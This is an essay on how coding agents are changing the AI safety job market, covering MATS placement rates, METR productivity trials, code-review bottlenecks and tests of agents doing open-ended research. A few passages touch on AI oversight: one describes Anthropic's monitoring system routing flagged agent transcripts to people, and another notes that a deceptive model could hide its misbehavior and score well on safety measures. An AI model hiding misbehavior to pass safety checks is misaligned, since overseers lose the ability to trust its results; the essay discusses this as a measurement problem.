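In an earlier survey, 46 percent of alumni from MATS's first four programs replied. Of these, 54 percent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. The figure for all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 25 percent, if none of the non-respondents got that far, to 79 percent, if all of them did. With the same response rate, if 80 percent of respondents worked in AI safety, the figure for all alumni would be between 37 and 91 percent.

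The 80 percent figure probably can't apply to every fellowship. If it did, 1,600 to 2,000 of the expected 2026 graduates would work in the field. The 80,000 Hours board lists only about 1,500 AI-related jobs of all kinds in a year, so some graduates would have to find unadvertised jobs or live on research grants. The figure may also count people who start another fellowship as "working in AI safety".

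Even if the 80 percent placement rate is accurate, it covers only the people MATS chose. For summer 2026, it would mean about 100 people out of 2,203 applicants. MATS selects people who are nearly ready, so many of them might have found jobs without it. Still, a high placement rate is hard to explain if fellows have entirely the wrong skills. It fits better with a field that hires most of the applicants near the top and has no good way to bring the others up to that level.

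Some graduates also go on to work on AI capabilities. MATS listed three such alumni, two of whom were helping to train new models on Anthropic's pretraining team. These two may be gaining the frontier-scale experience that independent evaluators find hard to hire for.

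## How coding agents change the engineering skills in demand

Fellowship graduates who run experiments quickly but need supervision already have trouble getting hired, and coding agents may make it harder. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more.

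They also told MATS that senior engineers used agents far better than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agent wrote, and someone had to rewrite it later. If that is right, the scarce engineers will be those who can judge whether code is good.

### How much faster agents make engineers

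In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Today's agents can do much more on their own than the tools of that time, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers also misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, which is still a reason to be careful with impressions like those MATS collected.

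METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less, but both results are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

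METR, whose staff work in AI safety, estimated from the transcripts of seven of its technical employees in January 2026 that agents made the tasks they helped with 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats this as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because people use agents most where agents help most. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

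The best long-term evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had told them to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The monthly average per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues also compared developers with coworkers in the same months, and more cautiously attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Even that figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, which makes it an unusually favorable case.

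### Whether senior engineers use agents better

Results from the same company seem at first to contradict what employers told MATS. Adopting AI raised output by 27 percent among engineers below senior level, 42 percent among senior engineers and 39 percent among the more experienced staff engineers. These differences could be due to chance.

But pull request counts don't measure design quality, so a junior who submits twice as much tangled code looks as productive as a senior who submits twice as much clean code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest gains from agents and the most trouble reviewing their code. That would explain why juniors look good in the company's numbers and bad to the managers MATS interviewed.

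Knowing a particular codebase may matter as much as seniority. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines 6,819 pull requests that agents wrote and open-source projects accepted. Core developers, who know a project well, reviewed the agents' work more deeply and suggested other solutions. Occasional contributors tended to merge it before they had finished checking. Even a very senior engineer starts as an occasional contributor on a new project.

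He and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing newer and older code. AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent gain could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, agents don't seem to have made the ability to work in a large, old codebase much less valuable, and employers told MATS that candidates lacked this ability.

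Years of experience are at best a rough guide to who can supervise a coding agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that during Microsoft's rollout of coding agents in early 2026, junior engineers were less likely than mid-level ones to try one of the tools, and senior engineers were more likely. One developer thought the tools suited senior people because they can split work into pieces small enough for an agent to write and a person to review. But a senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) said that some seniors direct models worse than juniors who started their careers with AI.

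### Why checking becomes the limiting step

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its *When AI builds itself* also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In August, Anthropic still didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

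These figures are compatible because writing code is only part of the work. If agents make a share *p* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster, the researcher works only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant code couldn't make the researcher more than twice as fast, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

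An invented example shows how this affects hiring. A safety team has two juniors who write code and two seniors who choose the experiments, check the results and look after the shared computing cluster. Everyone works 40 hours a week. Each experiment takes 20 hours of coding and 10 hours of the seniors' time. Agents then cut the coding to 2 hours. The last column assumes the seniors also need 6 more hours per experiment to work out what the code does, because nobody on the team wrote it.

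| | Before agents | With agents | With agents and slower checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments the juniors can write per week | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Experiments the seniors can handle per week | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Experiments the team finishes | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Gain from hiring another junior | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from hiring another senior | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |

Before it adopts coding agents, this team should hire another junior. Once it uses them, another junior adds nothing unless they can take over some of the seniors' work. In the last column, writing code is ten times faster, but the team finishes only 25 percent more experiments.

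The software company ran into this problem when its pull requests roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, and AI reviewers took over much of the work. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but reversals wouldn't show whether the design was slowly becoming harder to maintain. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

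Employers who are short of people to check code can check less of it instead of hiring more people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Among contributors who seem to run fleets of agents, the human review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

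Safety teams are probably less able to cut back on checking, because a faulty experiment can produce a believable number. In the Corvid example, the data software cut off the denials without crashing. A coding agent could write that software in minutes and make the same mistake, and an automated test would catch it only if somebody had thought to test for it.

Checking agents' work can require choosing which parts people should review. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week and sends about 50 of them to people, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Because only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, the engineer who decides how the system ranks transcripts has more influence over what Anthropic notices than any single reviewer.

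It's less clear whether running shared systems will stay a scarce skill. More experiments put more load on a cluster, and someone has to decide who gets the chips and what the agents can access. But agents are already good at some repairs. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken a person two to three days.

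### Good engineering and bad research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) directly tested whether agents can do a research engineer's whole job by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was an AI safety paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, on how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

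The agents did essentially all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent found the missing directory that was causing the crashes. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

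The agents' engineering worked, but they lacked good research judgment here, which is the skill employers told MATS was hardest to find. A person with that skill would have known that a failed test on a tiny dataset is weak evidence about an idea. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, but Kirgis and colleagues haven't yet reported results for newer models. The agents also wrote code for a single project and left it scattered across many folders, so the test doesn't show that they could maintain software that a whole team depends on.

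### Whether job requirements have changed

Some employers now treat supervising agents as a basic skill. In its June 2026 notice, the UK AI Security Institute required scientists and engineers to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while maintaining the quality of the work. For engineers, a record of getting agents to do useful work at scale was an advantage but not a requirement. Redwood Research and Google DeepMind's safety team also expect their engineers to work with agents.

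The older requirements remain. The institute still wanted strong software engineers. Anthropic listed the same skills for its alignment job in June 2026 as in January, although Claude was writing most of the company's code by then. Employers may think that only people who can write good code can recognize it, or they may be slow to update their advertisements.

There is no clear sign yet that junior jobs are disappearing. The institute's notice was open to people with a range of experience. Only 6 percent of openings in the June 2026 hiring snapshot were for people early in their careers, but no earlier count used the same method, so we can't tell whether that share has fallen. The employers MATS interviewed were talking about changes over two to five years, and less than a year had passed since the interviews.

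Coding agents could increase the demand for engineers. Labs told MATS in 2024 that they had a long backlog of experiments. If agents reduce the work each experiment takes, a lab may run many more of them and need just as many people to check the results.

### Whether agents will supply the judgment too

Anthropic suggests that research judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. By its own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. If that trend continues, an engineer hired for good judgment in 2026 could find much of it automated within two to five years.

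Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at avoiding mistakes, but the results don't show that they choose as well as a good researcher.

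A stronger case comes from research on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97 percent. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

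The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference from the two rejected papers. An agent that can see its score can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works, which makes up for poor judgment about each one. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no such score, but they point out that the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted the weak drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human authors. One of the outside AI reviewing tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. If an AI reviewer can tell good research from bad, developers could use it to train agents to have better judgment. But both papers were bad, so the stricter reviewer may just reject everything.

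Safety research may need human judgment for longer than other AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehavior. A team can't let agents optimize a safety score if a deceptive model would also score well. It also can't rely entirely on one model to check another if both might have the same flaw.

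None of these studies followed AI safety teams long enough to show what happens to their hiring. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and whether AI speeds up safety work as much as other research. If a safety team's engineers moved from writing code to checking it while the team kept growing, that would support the forecast employers gave MATS. A shrinking team would suggest that agents had taken over some of the checking too, or that the team had stopped doing it.

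Employers could also create a new shortage by acting on the forecast too early. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Today's senior engineers learned to recognize bad code partly by writing and fixing it. If safety teams stop hiring juniors because agents write the code, they will have to find another way to train the people who check it.
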